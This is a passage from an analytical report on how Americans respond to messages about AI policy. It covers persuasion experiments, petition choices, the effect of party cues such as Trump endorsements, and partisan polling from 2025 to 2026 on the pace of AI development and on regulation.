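This is the best evidence for parallel persuasion about AI, though it is weaker than the sample size suggests. If the sample were split evenly between left-leaning and right-leaning people, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about 5 points for the pessimistic statement. That is most of the statement's total effect, so right-leaning people could have moved noticeably less without the researchers detecting it. The finding on knowledge has a similar weakness, but it is still evidence against the idea that messages work mainly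 on people who know little about AI, an idea that fitted the results of Kestin and Soares' event at Harvard.

The researchers also compared people who had been optimistic about AI beforehand with people who had been pessimistic. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among pessimists, and the pessimistic statement increased mentions of job losses mainly among optimists. Motivated reasoning predicts the reverse, that each group would mostly accept the statement it already agreed with. Pessimists were already more likely to mention job losses, though, so there was less scope for the pessimistic statement to increase how often they did. The result shows that optimists didn't reject bad news, but it is weaker evidence of how open pessimists are to more of it.

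Participants could also choose to support one of three Change.org petitions, or none. About 45% of the control group were willing to support one. The optimistic statement lowered that share by about 3 percentage points and the balanced one by about 3.5. The pessimistic statement had no detectable effect on it, even though it made people want the government to act. Only about 3% of participants went on to actually sign a petition.

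The statements also made people who chose a petition more likely to choose the balanced one. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians gain little from taking an extreme position on AI, partly because nobody knows who will benefit or lose from the technology. This explanation fits 2024 better than the autumn of 2026, when candidates were campaigning on data centers and voters had begun to rank AI higher among their priorities.

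Among people over 65, people outside work and education, and people with negative feelings about technology, the statements instead shifted choices toward the optimistic and pessimistic petitions. The researchers compared many groups, so some of these exceptions may be due to chance.

None of the effects on policy preferences was detectable about two months later among the 2,991 people who answered a second survey. The groups were small enough that an effect of 4 points could have persisted undetected.

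The experiment is a limited guide to partisan responses because its statements were about jobs and the economy, not AI misbehavior, and its fictitious politician belonged to no party. Its "politicized" messages therefore lacked a party label, the feature most likely to divide Republicans and Democrats.

### Attaching a politician's name

A *party cue* is information about which party or politician supports a policy. No known published experiment has randomly varied party cues for an AI policy. The closest evidence is a December 2025 poll for Demand Progress (2025), a progressive campaign group, about a bill to stop states from regulating AI. When no sponsor was named, 57% of Democrats sided against the bill. Later in the poll, respondents were told that Trump and some Republicans were its main proponents, and 71% of Democrats wanted their leaders to oppose it.

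Trump's name may have added to Democrats' opposition, but the second question also asked about party leaders instead of the respondents' own views, and Democrats all answered the two questions in the same order. The pollster did not ask Republicans the second question. Their answers would have been more informative, because Democrats had no loyalty to Trump to weigh against their opinion of the bill.

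Experiments on other subjects suggest that Trump's name could matter a lot. Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* describes a randomized test by Politico and the polling company Public First. The median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month more in taxes for a bill that Trump endorsed. Trump opponents would give up roughly $33 a month in savings to resist a bill he backed. On some measures, his endorsement had more than twice the effect of one from Republican lawmakers.

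*Causal Effects of a Trump Endorsement on Voter Preferences* found more mixed results. Republicans cared more about a hypothetical candidate's policies than about Trump's endorsement. But when the policies were unusual for the party, the endorsement significantly changed how likely members of both parties were to vote for the candidate. AI may be more like the unusual case, since Republicans have no long-established position on it to guide voters.

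Republicans also receive conflicting signals. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, criticized the idea of overriding state AI laws (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that Trump voters in Republican states preferred candidates who would regulate AI companies. Voters in its survey agreed more strongly with statements by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by the AI investor Marc Andreessen. The three statements differed in content as well as in who made them, so this isn't a test of party cues.

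### Republicans and Trump's opposition to a slowdown

Trump objects to slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage, according to the Associated Press. Republicans may have moved toward that position in 2026. Excluding people who weren't sure, about 77% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans told YouGov around June 1 that AI was advancing too quickly. In the Associated Press poll published in October, the figures were about 75% and 50%.

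These two polls agree about Democrats but differ by about 20 points on Republicans. Comparisons between different pollsters are normally almost worthless, but a difference in wording could explain this gap only if it affected Republicans almost alone. It is therefore plausible that Republican concern about speed really fell, though the polls may also have reached different kinds of Republicans.

Even if the decline was real, Trump may not have caused it. The best-known calls for a slowdown that autumn came from the heads of AI companies, whose warnings had already failed to move the conservatives in Engagious' research. Concern about China may also be a separate cause. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a September Politico poll in which many Americans, particularly Trump's voters, wanted to stay ahead of other countries in AI even though they recognized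 serious risks from it. Trump may have persuaded them of this, or he may just share their view.

Any change seems to be in views on the pace of development more than on regulation. Republican voters had resisted a hands-off approach for some time. In August 2025, soon after the White House published a plan that opposed regulating AI, CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported majority support in both parties for five regulatory proposals. Respondents found the argument that regulation harms innovation persuasive but supported the proposals anyway. In *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026), a May news report, the former White House adviser Dean Ball said that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the case for no regulation. In the autumn, most Republicans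 (61%) still wanted more regulation.

Many Republicans may not know where Trump stands on AI. In the September survey *Trump and AI*, 42% of Republicans thought he put innovation first, 28% thought he put safety first, and 30% weren't sure. Although 77% approved of his performance as president, only 40% approved of how he handled AI. Most of that gap was uncertainty, since 42% had no opinion on his AI policy and 18% disapproved. Party loyalty can't do much to shape how Republicans react to an AI incident if they don't know which reaction he would support. They could become harder to persuade as they learn his position, or they could keep their own view, as most have on regulation.
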